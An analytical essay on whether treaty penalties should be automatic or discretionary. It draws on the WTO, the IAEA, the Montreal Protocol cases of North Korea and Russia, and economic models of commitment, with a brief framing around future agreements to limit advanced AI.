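# Automatic and Discretionary Enforcement of Treaties, and What Each Would Mean for Agreements on AI

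## What makes a treaty's response to a violation automatic or discretionary?

Treaty enforcement is whatever the parties to an international agreement do when one of them breaks it. Governments have no authority above them comparable to the police and courts within a country, so the states that draft a treaty have to decide among themselves what the penalty for a violation will be and who will impose it. Under automatic enforcement, they write the response into the treaty in advance. For example, if inspectors measure more than a stated tonnage of a banned chemical, a stated penalty begins on a stated day. Under discretionary enforcement, a council of governments takes up each case as it arises and does whatever its members can agree on.

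Both designs have weaknesses. Governments on a council may go easy on their allies, customers and creditors. A penalty fixed in advance can fall on a state that did nothing wrong, or on one powerful enough to refuse it. The drafters of an agreement to limit advanced AI would have to choose between these designs or, more likely, combine them.

Many treaties contain no penalty for violations. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of 234 international agreements and found punishment provisions in 77 of them, about a third. The share was 46% for economic agreements, 44% for human rights, 17% for security and 9% for the environment. These counts include treaties that merely let a state complain to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response, so penalties that take effect without a political decision must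 be rarer.

### Six links between a promise and a penalty

A treaty can be automatic in one respect and discretionary in the next, so it helps to break enforcement into six links:

1. The obligation, meaning what the state has promised to do or not to do.
2. Monitoring, the means by which others learn what the state is actually doing.
3. The finding, a formal determination that a state has broken a treaty obligation.
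4. The decision to respond.
5. Carrying out the response.
6. Lifting it.

The state whose compliance is in question is the accused state, whether or not it turns out to have done anything.

Each link can follow a rule or depend on someone's choice. A limit in tonnes leaves little room for dispute, but under a duty to take "appropriate" steps, whoever interprets that word decides whether a country has complied. Monitoring varies in the same way. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives inspectors access "at all times" to the places and data covered by the agency's safeguards, which are checks on civilian nuclear material. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a committee that examines suspected violations. Under the procedure in the UN Environment Programme's *Annex II* (1998), the committee can gather information inside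 a country only if that country invites it.

Treaties also differ in who decides whether a violation occurred. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), panelists write the report on a dispute as individuals, without instructions from governments. At the IAEA, inspectors report what they saw, but a Board of Governors made up of states decides whether it amounts to non-compliance.

Drafters tend to forget the last step, ending the penalty. If the treaty states the condition for ending it, the violator knows what it has to do. If a council must vote to end it, a rival on the council can keep the penalty going after the violator has reformed, and a friendly member can press to end it early.

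A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that sets off a response when it is met. The condition can be a finding or a bare fact, such as an unpaid bill.

### Four grades of automaticity

A treaty's response to a violation is automatic if it follows from a finding of violation unless someone acts to stop it, and discretionary if it happens only when a political body decides on it in the particular case. Treaties range between the two, and most of what drafters have tried fits into four grades.

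A treaty's response is most automatic when the treaty itself sets the consequence and no vote is needed to impose it. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the UN's *Committee on Contributions* page, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its unpaid dues reach the amount it owed for the preceding two full years. When journalists asked about this in January 2026, a UN spokesman said the Secretary-General does not decide the matter: "It's in the Charter" (China Daily, 2026). A few weeks later, Venezuela and eight other countries had lost their votes, according to *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly*, by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). The Assembly still has some discretion, because it may let a state vote if the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. ISHR, a human rights organisation, lists São Tomé and Príncipe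 as a country that kept its vote this way.

Some responses take effect unless somebody blocks them, and the WTO is the standard example. Under an ordinary consensus rule, any one member can stop a measure, including the accused state. Under reverse consensus, the measure passes unless every member agrees to reject it. A state that has won a WTO dispute and still sees no change may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, and the members must grant it unless they all agree to refuse. Refusal is close to impossible because the state asking would have to vote against its own request. A WTO brochure credits the rule with keeping the parties' political weight out of the outcome. That is true of the vote, but the rule can't support so strong a claim about the rest of the process, because the winner still has to ask for permission and then retaliate itself.

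A treaty further along this range imposes a duty to decide on a response but leaves the content of the decision open. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the conference of member states to "take the necessary measures" against a violation, but the conference decides which measures are necessary. It may suspend the violator's rights, recommend collective measures, or do neither. It must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the UN, but it also judges which cases are that grave. A mild response can therefore satisfy this kind of duty.

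The Montreal Protocol is at the fully discretionary end of the range. After its committee reports on a case, the parties "may" call for steps to bring the state back into compliance. UNEP's *Decision III/2* states that the committee's recommendations must always go to the parties for the final decision. A draft list of possible steps, UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991), ranged from technical and financial help through cautions to the suspension of rights under the treaty.

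Foster and Voigt (2024) argue in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* that procedures of this kind, although they mostly lack punitive sanctions and do not produce legally binding outcomes, are quicker and cheaper than litigation and suit problems in which all states share an interest. The Montreal procedure lets a state report itself when its best efforts have failed, which few governments would do if a fixed penalty followed.

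A single treaty can contain both automatic and discretionary penalties, as Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute does. A member that owes two years' dues automatically loses its vote, much as at the UN. A member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or its agreements with the Agency loses its rights only if the Board recommends suspension and two thirds of the voting members agree. The penalties probably differ because anybody can count arrears, whereas governments will argue about what a violation is and how bad it was.

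The table sets out the three best-known systems link by link.

| Link | WTO | Montreal Protocol | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Trade agreements, as panels interpret them | Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals | Safeguards agreements on nuclear material |
| Monitoring | Up to members, who choose whether to complain | States' own data; visits by invitation | The Agency's inspectors |
| Finding | Independent panel; adoption by reverse consensus once any appeal is over | Ten-party committee advises; all parties decide | Board of Governors, by simple majority |
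| Decision to respond | Winner may ask to retaliate; approval by reverse consensus | Parties may call for steps | Board must report to the Security Council and may cut off assistance |
| Carrying out | The winning state, up to the level of the harm | The accused state, often with help; the parties, if they suspend its rights | The Agency and its members; the Security Council for anything heavier |
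| Lifting | Required once the offending measure is gone or the two sides settle | No condition in the procedure | No condition in the Statute |

None of the three systems in the table is automatic at every stage. The WTO comes closest at the finding and decision stages, but it leaves the earlier and later stages to the states in the dispute. The IAEA has the strongest monitoring of the three, but it passes the results to a political body.

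### Where allies can shield a violator

Allies who want to protect an accused state can decline to investigate, to find a violation, to respond to it, or to carry out a response that everyone agreed to.

The least conspicuous way to avoid responding to a violation is not to investigate it. A WTO panel examines a trade measure only if a member complains, and a member that depends on the accused state for its defence or exports may prefer to keep quiet. Under the Montreal Protocol, the accused state can prevent an investigation on its territory without help from allies, because the committee that reviews compliance can gather information there only if the state invites it.

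Whether an accused state's allies can prevent a finding depends mostly on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, as at the IAEA, the accused state needs half the votes cast to block a finding, while under consensus it needs only one ally. The Montreal Protocol's procedure bars any party involved in a case from helping to write the committee's recommendations on it, but the accused state's allies can still take part.

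A body can also make a finding and then not act on it. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Reporting that breach to the Security Council took a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and the Board adopted it only in September 2026, fifteen months later. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, Al-Monitor (2026) reported, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Statute requires such a report but sets no deadline, which left the timing to politics. Governments friendly to Iran did not necessarily cause the delay, since the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which proposed the resolution, may have had their own reasons to wait.

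Last, states can approve a penalty and then not apply it. When the WTO authorizes a state to retaliate, the state can choose not to. Governments that vote for a trade ban can tell their customs officers not to check shipments closely.

It is difficult to measure how often this kind of protection happens because a violation that nobody looked for leaves no record, but Koremenos offers some indirect evidence. Fourteen treaties in the sample lacked penalties that a statistical model predicted they would have, based on the problems each treaty had to solve. On two indices of democracy, these treaties had more politically mixed memberships than the rest. Koremenos suggests that leaving penalties unwritten may make it easier to treat a like-minded government's violation as less serious. This explanation fits the pattern, but fourteen treaties are few, a third democracy index showed no such relationship,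 and the difference in how the members voted at the UN was too small to mean much.

### Same rule, different cost

A well-drafted rule can reduce favouritism, but enforcement can still be uneven in a way that drafting alone does not fix. Enforcement is formally even if the same rule applies to every party, and effectively even if the same violation has comparably serious consequences for every party, whatever its power. Article 19 of the UN Charter is formally even, since any member that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. But the rule doesn't affect votes elsewhere, so a permanent member of the Security Council would keep its veto there, and would presumably be hurt much less than a small state for which the Assembly is the main forum.

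An invented case shows how a response can be even in one sense but not the other. Suppose a treaty caps each party's output of a toxic solvent at 100 tonnes a year, and the available penalty is a ban on the violator's chemical exports. Two states, Velda and Korrin, each make 130 tonnes. Velda has an economy of $40 billion and exports $2 billion of chemicals a year. Korrin, a major power, has an economy of $10 trillion and exports $20 billion.

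In the fully discretionary version of the treaty, a council of fifteen governments decides every step by majority vote, and eight of the fifteen either host Korrin's troops or owe it money. When a neighbour complains about Velda, the council sends inspectors, finds a violation and votes for the ban. The other parties apply it because they can buy their chemicals elsewhere. Velda gets back under the cap within a year, but the ban lasts three years because lifting it also takes a vote and one council member wants a favour in return.

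When a neighbour complains about Korrin, the council writes a letter asking for clarification, so the two cases already differ at the monitoring stage. Korrin's friends have a new chance to weaken the response at every step. If a leak later forces an inspection, the council can note the results "with concern" and make no finding. If it has to make a finding, it can offer technical help instead of imposing a ban.

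In the largely automatic version, inspectors visit every registered plant each March and September. A technical body of experts, who establish the facts and do not represent governments, finds a violation whenever output exceeds the cap by more than the measurement error. The ban starts thirty days later unless every party agrees to reject it, and it ends after two clean inspections. Velda and Korrin get the same treatment up to the thirtieth day. Korrin's eight friends cannot stop the ban, because the neighbour's vote alone is enough to prevent its rejection.

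The two cases diverge when other governments have to carry out the ban. Shutting out Velda means replacing $2 billion of supplies. Shutting out Korrin means replacing $20 billion, while Korrin threatens to call in loans and bring its troops home. States that were glad to threaten the penalty when they signed no longer think it is worth imposing (economists call this time inconsistency), and some of them let Korrin's cargoes through. Even if they all enforced the ban, Velda would lose exports worth 5% of its economy and Korrin only 0.2%, so Velda's loss would be 25 times as large relative to its economy. Still, to help Korrin under the automatic treaty, its friends have to break the treaty themselves, whereas under the council they only had to vote no.

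## Why would states bind themselves to punish before they know who will cheat?

How well the solvent treaty's automatic ban would hold against Korrin depends on what Korrin's friends would lose by breaking the treaty. It may also seem odd that they signed at all, since each accepted a duty to punish without knowing whether the violator would be a rival, a friend or a country too powerful to provoke. The usual explanation comes from monetary economics, where economists have argued for decades over whether governments do better by following a rule or deciding case by case.

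### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates time inconsistency with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there. Once the houses exist, though, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for flood defences it never wanted. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but a government known for doing that would get fewer inventions.

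The officials in these examples may be honest, far-sighted and well informed. Kydland and Prescott's argument against giving policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil" but that, when they choose what is best today, they ignore how expectations of that choice affected what people did earlier.

A two-period version of the model shows what drops out. Let S be the welfare the government wants to maximise, x₁ and x₂ the public's choices in the first and second periods, and g₂ the government's policy in the second. A government that waits until the second period can no longer affect x₁, so it picks the policy at which

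(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + ∂S/∂g₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself in the first period would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂x₁/∂g₂ measures how much people change their early behaviour in response to the policy they expect later. In a treaty, x₁ would be a state's decision whether to cheat and g₂ the punishment, so the extra term is the value of deterrence. When a council meets to discuss a violation, the cheating has already happened, so members who choose what is best from then on leave that term out.

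A government can sometimes keep a promise without a law to force it, because people stop trusting it once it breaks one. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how far reputation can go for a government that has promised low inflation. In their model inflation is costly, but inflation above the rate that people expected brings some benefit, such as lower unemployment. If π is the inflation rate and πᵉ the expected rate, the government's net cost in each period is

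(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where a and b are the weights on the cost and the benefit. A government that keeps to zero inflation has a cost of zero. One that decides afresh each period will choose a rate of b/a, but people see that coming, so the surprise never works and the government bears a cost of b²/2a for nothing. The temptation is to promise zero, win people's trust and then inflate at b/a, which gains it b²/2a.

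Barro and Gordon assume that people respond to a broken promise by expecting high inflation for one period. The government then loses b²/2a, as much as it gained by breaking the promise, but the loss comes a period later and so counts for only q times as much, where q is a discount factor below one. The punishment is therefore always smaller than the temptation, and the promise of zero inflation fails. The lowest rate the government can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), which rises as the government cares less about the future. It is about 5% of the rate under discretion when q is 0.9 and a third when q is 0.5.

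### What it costs to punish a friend

Barro and Gordon's general principle is that a rule is credible only if the loss from breaking it at least equals the gain. This carries over to a state that has promised to punish treaty violations, except that its temptation is to let a violator off. Let B be the benefit of punishing after the fact, for example by pushing the violator back into compliance or warning others. Let c be the cost of punishing this particular violator, in lost trade, a strained alliance or retaliation, and let R be the cost of breaking one's own rule. The state will punish if

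B + R ≥ c.

Suppose that B is 5, in arbitrary units, and that a state loses 3 by punishing an adversary, 8 by punishing an ally and 20 by punishing a great power. When a council has full discretion, R is close to zero, because a member that votes against a penalty breaks no promise. Suppose an automatic rule raises R to 4.

| Violator | Cost of punishing (c) | No rule (B + R = 5) | Rule (B + R = 9) |
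|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 3 | Punishes | Punishes |
| Ally | 8 | Lets it off | Punishes |
| Great power | 20 | Lets it off | Lets it off |

The rule makes the state punish the ally, and would also make it punish any other violator that costs more than 5 and at most 9 to punish. R would have to be at least 15 for the state to punish the great power. Rules therefore reduce favouritism only when the state would lose at least as much by ignoring them as by following them.

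With the same numbers, a state might have reason to accept such a rule. Suppose a violation by the ally would do the state 12 units of harm, and the ally will certainly cheat if it expects no punishment. Without a rule, the state loses 12. With one, the state loses nothing if the ally believes the threat and complies. If the ally cheats anyway, the state loses the 12 and another 3 by punishing, since imposing the penalty does it 8 units of harm and brings back only 5. Let d be the probability that the rule deters the ally. The state does better with the rule when 15(1 − d) is less than 12, or when d is above 0.2. It can therefore make sense to commit to punishing a friend even if the threat will probably fail. The state also benefits because other governments promise to punish their own friends for harming it.

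A weak rule leaves the state worse off if the violator is the great power. The great power knows the state still won't punish it, and the state now loses 4 for breaking its word. A government that expected only great powers to cheat would do better to stay out of the treaty or negotiate an exemption.

Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, gives a related reason why governments often choose weaker commitments than they could. A company that breaks a contract normally pays damages, so the other party gains what the company loses. Penalties between states seldom compensate the victim in this way. Damage to the violator's reputation, for example, gives the victim little or nothing. A tougher treaty may therefore prevent some violations but increase the states' combined loss from each one that still occurs, and governments have to weigh these effects against each other when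 they draft it.

States may also free-ride on each other's enforcement. In *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, Yang (2006) points out that all the parties benefit when someone punishes a violator, so each has a reason to leave the job to others, and the vast majority of treaty violations go unanswered. If a state in the example expects others to act, its own B may fall to zero. Without a rule, it would then let off even the adversary. With R at 4, it would still punish the adversary but would again let off the ally. A rule may therefore be useful even in a treaty whose members have no allies to protect, because it gets somebody to act.

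### Where the cost of breaking a rule comes from

Drafters can write down a penalty and a date, but they can't simply write down R, because it depends on what other people do when a government breaks its word. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a commitment binds only if the government makes it in front of an audience that can notice a breach and will punish it. Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church before their relatives. Only the dinner leaves room to disagree later about whether anyone promised anything.

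Automatic rules probably raise R mainly by making a breach easy to see. Kydland and Prescott want policy rules to be simple so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. If a treaty sets a trade ban to begin on the thirtieth day, a government that lets cargoes through on the thirty-first has plainly broken it. If the treaty contains only a vaguely worded duty to respond, onlookers can't identify when a government has broken it.

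Even a visible breach goes unpunished if nobody cares about it, and Lohmann doubts that international institutions have many people who do. Voters can remove a government, but they rarely follow technical matters and have little patience for excuses. There are too few specialists to swing an election, though they can tell a good excuse from a bad one. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its money supply target, explained why to specialists and kept its reputation. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments on condition that they reform their economies, but it has a poor record of getting them to comply. Lohmann attributes this partly to the indifference of voters in the rich member countries.

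If that is right, R will be small for many treaties, especially technical ones. Governments can raise it by tying one agreement to others. Lohmann gives the example of the European Monetary System, which linked exchange rates before the euro. A government that left it risked losing cooperation on unrelated European business. R may also vary with the violator. Voters who would be angry if their government spared a small ally might forgive it for sparing a great power to avoid a trade war. R would then be lowest against great powers, where it is most needed.

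Governments may not want a high R in any case. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that the more strongly policymakers commit to a currency rule, the more they lose by deviating from it, which is a key reason they hold back from strong commitments. Similarly, a government that has firmly committed to punish takes a loss if it shows mercy, even when it has good grounds to.

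### Can governments undo their own rule?

The governments that write an automatic penalty into a treaty can also take it out. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, raises this objection to a popular proposal for controlling inflation, in which a government hands monetary policy to an independent bank under a contract that rewards low inflation. The government still has a motive to inflate, and it also enforces the contract. Such contracts do not remove the problem, McCallum writes, "they merely relocate it". By the same reasoning, the parties to a treaty with an automatic penalty would not have to decide whether to punish an ally, but they would still have to decide whether to keep the rule that punishes it.

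Moving the question can still help if the second decision is harder to make than the first. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply to McCallum that political institutions can slow down the rewriting of a contract, reduce what a government gains from it or prevent it altogether. Kydland and Prescott had similarly suggested that new policy rules should take effect only after two years. Treaties have some of this inertia, since many governments must usually agree to an amendment and then ratify it. But this inertia doesn't stop the parties from leaving the rule in place and quietly not applying it.

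States have a strong motive to bind themselves in advance because a penalty usually hurts both sides. After a breach, the violator and the punisher can often both gain by cancelling the penalty and starting again. In the example with R at 4, a state loses 3 on balance if it punishes its ally and 4 if it lets the ally off. The ally can therefore escape by offering a concession worth slightly more than 1, while the adversary would have to offer more than 6. If all the parties agree to forgive the violation, R itself may disappear, since nobody is left to complain.

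States that expect forgiveness have less reason to comply. Barro and Gordon note that if a government could restore a lost reputation at once, the threat of losing it would deter nothing. A treaty can make renegotiation less attractive by keeping a penalty in place until inspectors confirm that the violation is over. The violator may still negotiate forgiveness, but any deal must include a return to compliance.

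Lohmann considers a government that can dismiss an independent central banker but would suffer politically for doing so. The banker ignores the government's wishes in ordinary times but gives way in a crisis, just enough to avoid dismissal, so policy changes without anyone breaking a rule. Lohmann regards this as a strength because it keeps a commitment firm most of the time and flexible in emergencies. It is less welcome in a treaty that is supposed to treat states evenly. If inspectors know that governments will override a finding against a great power, they may describe the evidence so cautiously that there is no finding to ignore, and R will never apply.

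A rule also ignores any fact that its drafters didn't name in advance, whereas a council can consider things that nobody foresaw. Orphanides (1999) shows in a model of monetary policy that when the flexibility of discretion is beneficial, adopting a rule is best only under certain circumstances. Barro and Gordon let their rule vary with economic conditions, which recovers part of this benefit, and treaties can do the same through escape clauses. But escape clauses work only for circumstances that drafters can describe and others can check, so when inspectors cannot tell an accident from cheating, an automatic penalty will sometimes fall on an innocent state.

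McCallum also argues that nobody needs a binding rule to behave well, because a central bank can simply decide not to inflate. In principle, a council could decide to punish friends and rivals alike. That seems harder, however, because a bank has to restrain only itself, while council members have different friends and each has to trust the others to vote to punish their own friends.

### Do violators need punishing at all?

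The argument so far depends on states breaking treaties because they gain by it. But the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think that governments mostly comply, and that violations usually result from ambiguous treaties, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic change beyond governments' control. They think the parties should solve these problems together by clearing up disputes over meaning, helping states that are unable to comply and making everyone's conduct more visible. Yang quotes them as calling the effort to devise sanctions for treaties "largely a waste of time". They also doubt that sanctions are legitimate, because only major powers can impose them on their own and because sanctions work best against weak countries.

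Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, because states may sign only treaties they would keep without it. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra that rehearses less plays easier music.

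Testing this requires knowing how difficult the treaty is. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that each start with a tariff of 100% and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a set number of periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, and matter less than the relationship between depth and punishment.

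Their historical evidence is suggestive. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no penalties and would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. World trade rules became more demanding and more strictly enforced around the time governments set up the WTO. In a follow-up, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. That fits the theory, but it does not show that strict enforcement made deep cuts possible, because governments that care a great deal about a problem may ask for both.

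Some deep treaties also had no penalties, such as the START agreement, which cut nuclear warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they looked, because the Soviet system that had built up those arsenals was gone. This is plausible, but it shows how much their argument depends on guessing what states would have done without a treaty.

The argument that some violations are deliberate is stronger. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, a Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Neither a vague text nor a lack of money explains why a navy would build a bigger ship than it admits to. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about, a problem that better monitoring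 alone would not have fixed.

The two sides may be describing different treaties, or different violations of the same one. If Chayes and Chayes are right about a particular obligation, an automatic penalty suits it poorly. No threat will deter a state that cannot comply, so d in the earlier calculation is close to zero and the parties bear the burden of punishments that achieve nothing. Help and clarification would do more good. If Downs and colleagues are right, states gain by cheating, and the parties need a penalty that the violator expects them to carry out. Automatic penalties therefore suit clear obligations that states can meet but could gain by breaking.

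Even then, the size of the penalty is a problem. Downs and colleagues insist that the violator must lose at least as much as it gained by cheating, which may be far more than the harm it did to anyone else. But larger penalties also tend to do more harm to the states that impose them. In the earlier example, each punisher would lose 20 from a full trade ban on the great power, so nobody imposes it. Suppose a state would lose 7 by imposing a narrower ban and gain 4. With R at 4, it would impose the ban, because 4 plus 4 is more than 7. But if the great power would lose only 6 from that ban and gain 10 by cheating, it will cheat and put up with the ban. The other parties then have to find a penalty that hurts the great power far more than it hurts them, or settle for a treaty that requires less of it.

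## How much of the Montreal Protocol's response to violations is automatic?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol decide case by case how to respond when a member exceeds its limits. Those limits would suit an automatic penalty, since they specify how many tonnes of each chemical a country may produce and consume each year. They are also demanding, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The one heavy penalty that is automatic is a trade ban, which applies only to countries outside the treaty.

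### From a complaint to a decision

Another party, the Secretariat or the state struggling to comply can start a case. Under the procedure published by UNEP, a party that complains must supply supporting information, and the Secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the accused state. That state has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require, but the Secretariat must pass the file on within six months of receiving the complaint. When the Secretariat notices a possible violation, it first asks the state to explain. If the state doesn't answer within three months, or informal contacts don't settle the matter, the Secretariat must report the case.

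The file goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments elected by the parties for two-year terms. Each of five UN regional groups fills two seats, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of background information on membership* (2026) explains. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, notes that the members represent their governments, whereas most supervisory committees of the International Labour Organization consist of individual experts. The Committee tries to establish the facts, looks for "an amicable solution" and sends its recommendation to the annual Meeting of the Parties, where all 198 parties can take part in the decision.

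This can take more than a year. A complaint filed in June could reach the Committee in December, a month after that year's meeting, and then wait until the following November for a decision. The parties also don't keep strictly to the written timetable. They should receive the Committee's report at least six weeks before they meet, but in 2025 the Committee finished work on 1 November, two days before the meeting opened. The procedure has only 16 paragraphs, and the Committee relies considerably on custom and precedent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Primer for Members* (2024).

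The procedure could have been tougher, but states that feared being found in breach resisted. The United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the original negotiations, which some Europeans took for a ploy to clutter the agenda. Victor reports that the Americans were less enthusiastic from 1990, because they might have been found in breach under a strong procedure over their payments to the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. Governments that doubted they could meet the protocol's limits also weakened the final text.

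### Routine checks, optional penalties

No government filed a formal case in the procedure's first five years, and the first governments to do so, in 1995, reported themselves. Cases more often begin with the figures that every party must submit each year. The Secretariat compares these figures with the limits without needing a vote. In October 2025 it identified 16 parties whose production or consumption was over the limit with no permitted use to explain the excess, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). This part of the system is close to automatic, and an accused state's allies have little chance to interfere.

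The parties have more discretion when they decide how to respond to a violation, because their list of possible measures, from assistance to the suspension of rights, doesn't say which violation calls for which measure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the parties cautioned Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate. They let Mali choose between submitting a plan to return to compliance and asking to revise its baseline, the past level of use from which required cuts are calculated. A higher baseline can bring a country back within its limit without any cut in use, and the parties approved baseline revisions for eleven countries at the same meeting.

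North Korea received the heaviest response. In 2020 it had submitted a plan to cut its production and consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of coolants that damage the ozone layer. The table gives the figures from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* in ODP-tonnes. This unit weights each tonne of a chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a once common ingredient of insulating foam.

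| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The parties cautioned North Korea in 2020, 2023 and 2024, and in November 2025 they suspended its HCFC trade with all other members. The Committee had never before recommended such a suspension, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The parties adopted this one without substantive discussion, and North Korea did not attend.

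An automatic ban would have started much sooner, but over a tiny excess. In 2021 North Korea exceeded its production limit by 0.01 tonnes, which its officials attributed to a calculation error. By waiting, the parties could distinguish that excess from the much larger one in 2023 and take into account that North Korea had ignored repeated requests for a formal explanation. They had tried assistance first, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15* put the aid approved for North Korea's compliance at $22.9 million.

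The suspension lasts until the Committee judges from reported data that North Korea has returned to compliance, or until the parties decide otherwise. The suspension alone may bring the country's consumption back within its limit. The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so North Korea's figures for 2024 imply net imports of about 30 ODP-tonnes, or 58% of its consumption. Without those imports, its consumption would drop far below the limit even if its government changed nothing, though its factories would still be producing too much.

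The exporting countries lost only 30 ODP-tonnes of annual sales of chemicals that they are phasing out anyway, so the case is a poor guide to how the parties would treat a major trading partner.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 of the Protocol requires members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. Anyone can check whether a country has ratified a treaty, so the ban applies without an investigation or a vote. The parties have discretion only over exemptions for non-members that obey the limits anyway, which those countries can request by submitting their data. According to Victor, the Committee had examined data from 22 states by the end of 1995 and accepted 13 of them as good enough.

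The ban also hurts its target more than the states that impose it, as the theory of commitment recommends. An outsider without its own chemical industry loses its supply of coolants, while members lose customers for products they have agreed to stop making. Victor thinks the threat helps explain why so many countries joined, but it is hard to say how much, because developing countries that joined also gained access to aid and a ten-year delay in phasing out the main chemicals.

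Now that every country has joined, the original ban no longer applies to any country. The parties have also applied the same method to later amendments, each of which countries must ratify separately. In 1997, for example, they banned trade in the pesticide methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the amendment controlling it. But Article 4 has never penalized violations, so a government that ratifies and then exceeds its limits keeps its trading rights unless the other parties vote to suspend them, as they did with North Korea.

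Members do face a nearly automatic penalty for failing to report data. In 1994 the parties decided to cut off funding to any developing country that did not report its baseline data within a year of the Fund approving its national programme and its projects to build up its administration. When Mauritania persistently failed to report, the Committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to aid and later deadlines. Mauritania sent the figures within days, before the parties could vote. This suggests that a penalty can work without being imposed if the accused state believes it is coming, though this is only one case and reporting data is easier than closing a factory.

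### Russia's missed deadline

Russia was a harder case. As an industrialised country, it had to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the start of 1996, except for a few essential uses. In mid-1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they would have trouble complying. The planned economies of all five were collapsing, and none could draw on the Multilateral Fund, which is only for developing countries.

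The parties took up the cases before the deadline passed. In December 1995 they adopted a decision that asked Russia for a detailed phase-out plan and annual progress reports, and limited its exports of the chemicals to a group of former Soviet states. Russia objected that the trade limits were discriminatory, but the meeting adopted the decision without a vote. The Committee had also heard from Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, which were not yet parties but traded closely with Russia.

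Much of the decision's force came from funding. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the treaty, agreed to pay for projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, but only if the Committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. Victor explains that this condition led the Committee to review the countries' progress regularly. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

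Withholding aid is an unusually easy penalty to carry out, because the states that impose it save money. Donors didn't have to sacrifice trade or an alliance to put pressure on Russia, which may be why the pressure was credible. However, the method doesn't work against a violator that doesn't need the aid, and it requires donors who are willing to fund a country that has missed its deadline. It is also discretionary throughout. The Committee had to approve the plans and judge the progress, and the treaty didn't specify what would happen if Russia fell behind.

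### Who sits on the Committee

Russia and Bulgaria sat on the Committee in 1995 while it considered their cases, and Ukraine joined in 1996. Each country could take part in the discussion of its own case, but the procedure barred it from helping to write the recommendation.

Governments have reason to care who is on the Committee, since its recommendations usually shape what the parties decide. At the November 2025 meeting, the Eastern European group failed to nominate anyone for its vacant seat. Some of its members wanted to exclude five Central Asian countries that had belonged to the group for decades. Czechia then nominated itself. Russia, supported by Kyrgyzstan, objected that only a regional group could nominate a candidate, although Kazakhstan had just nominated itself for a seat on another body without opposition. Twenty-four countries spoke in support of Czechia, and the argument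 went on past midnight.

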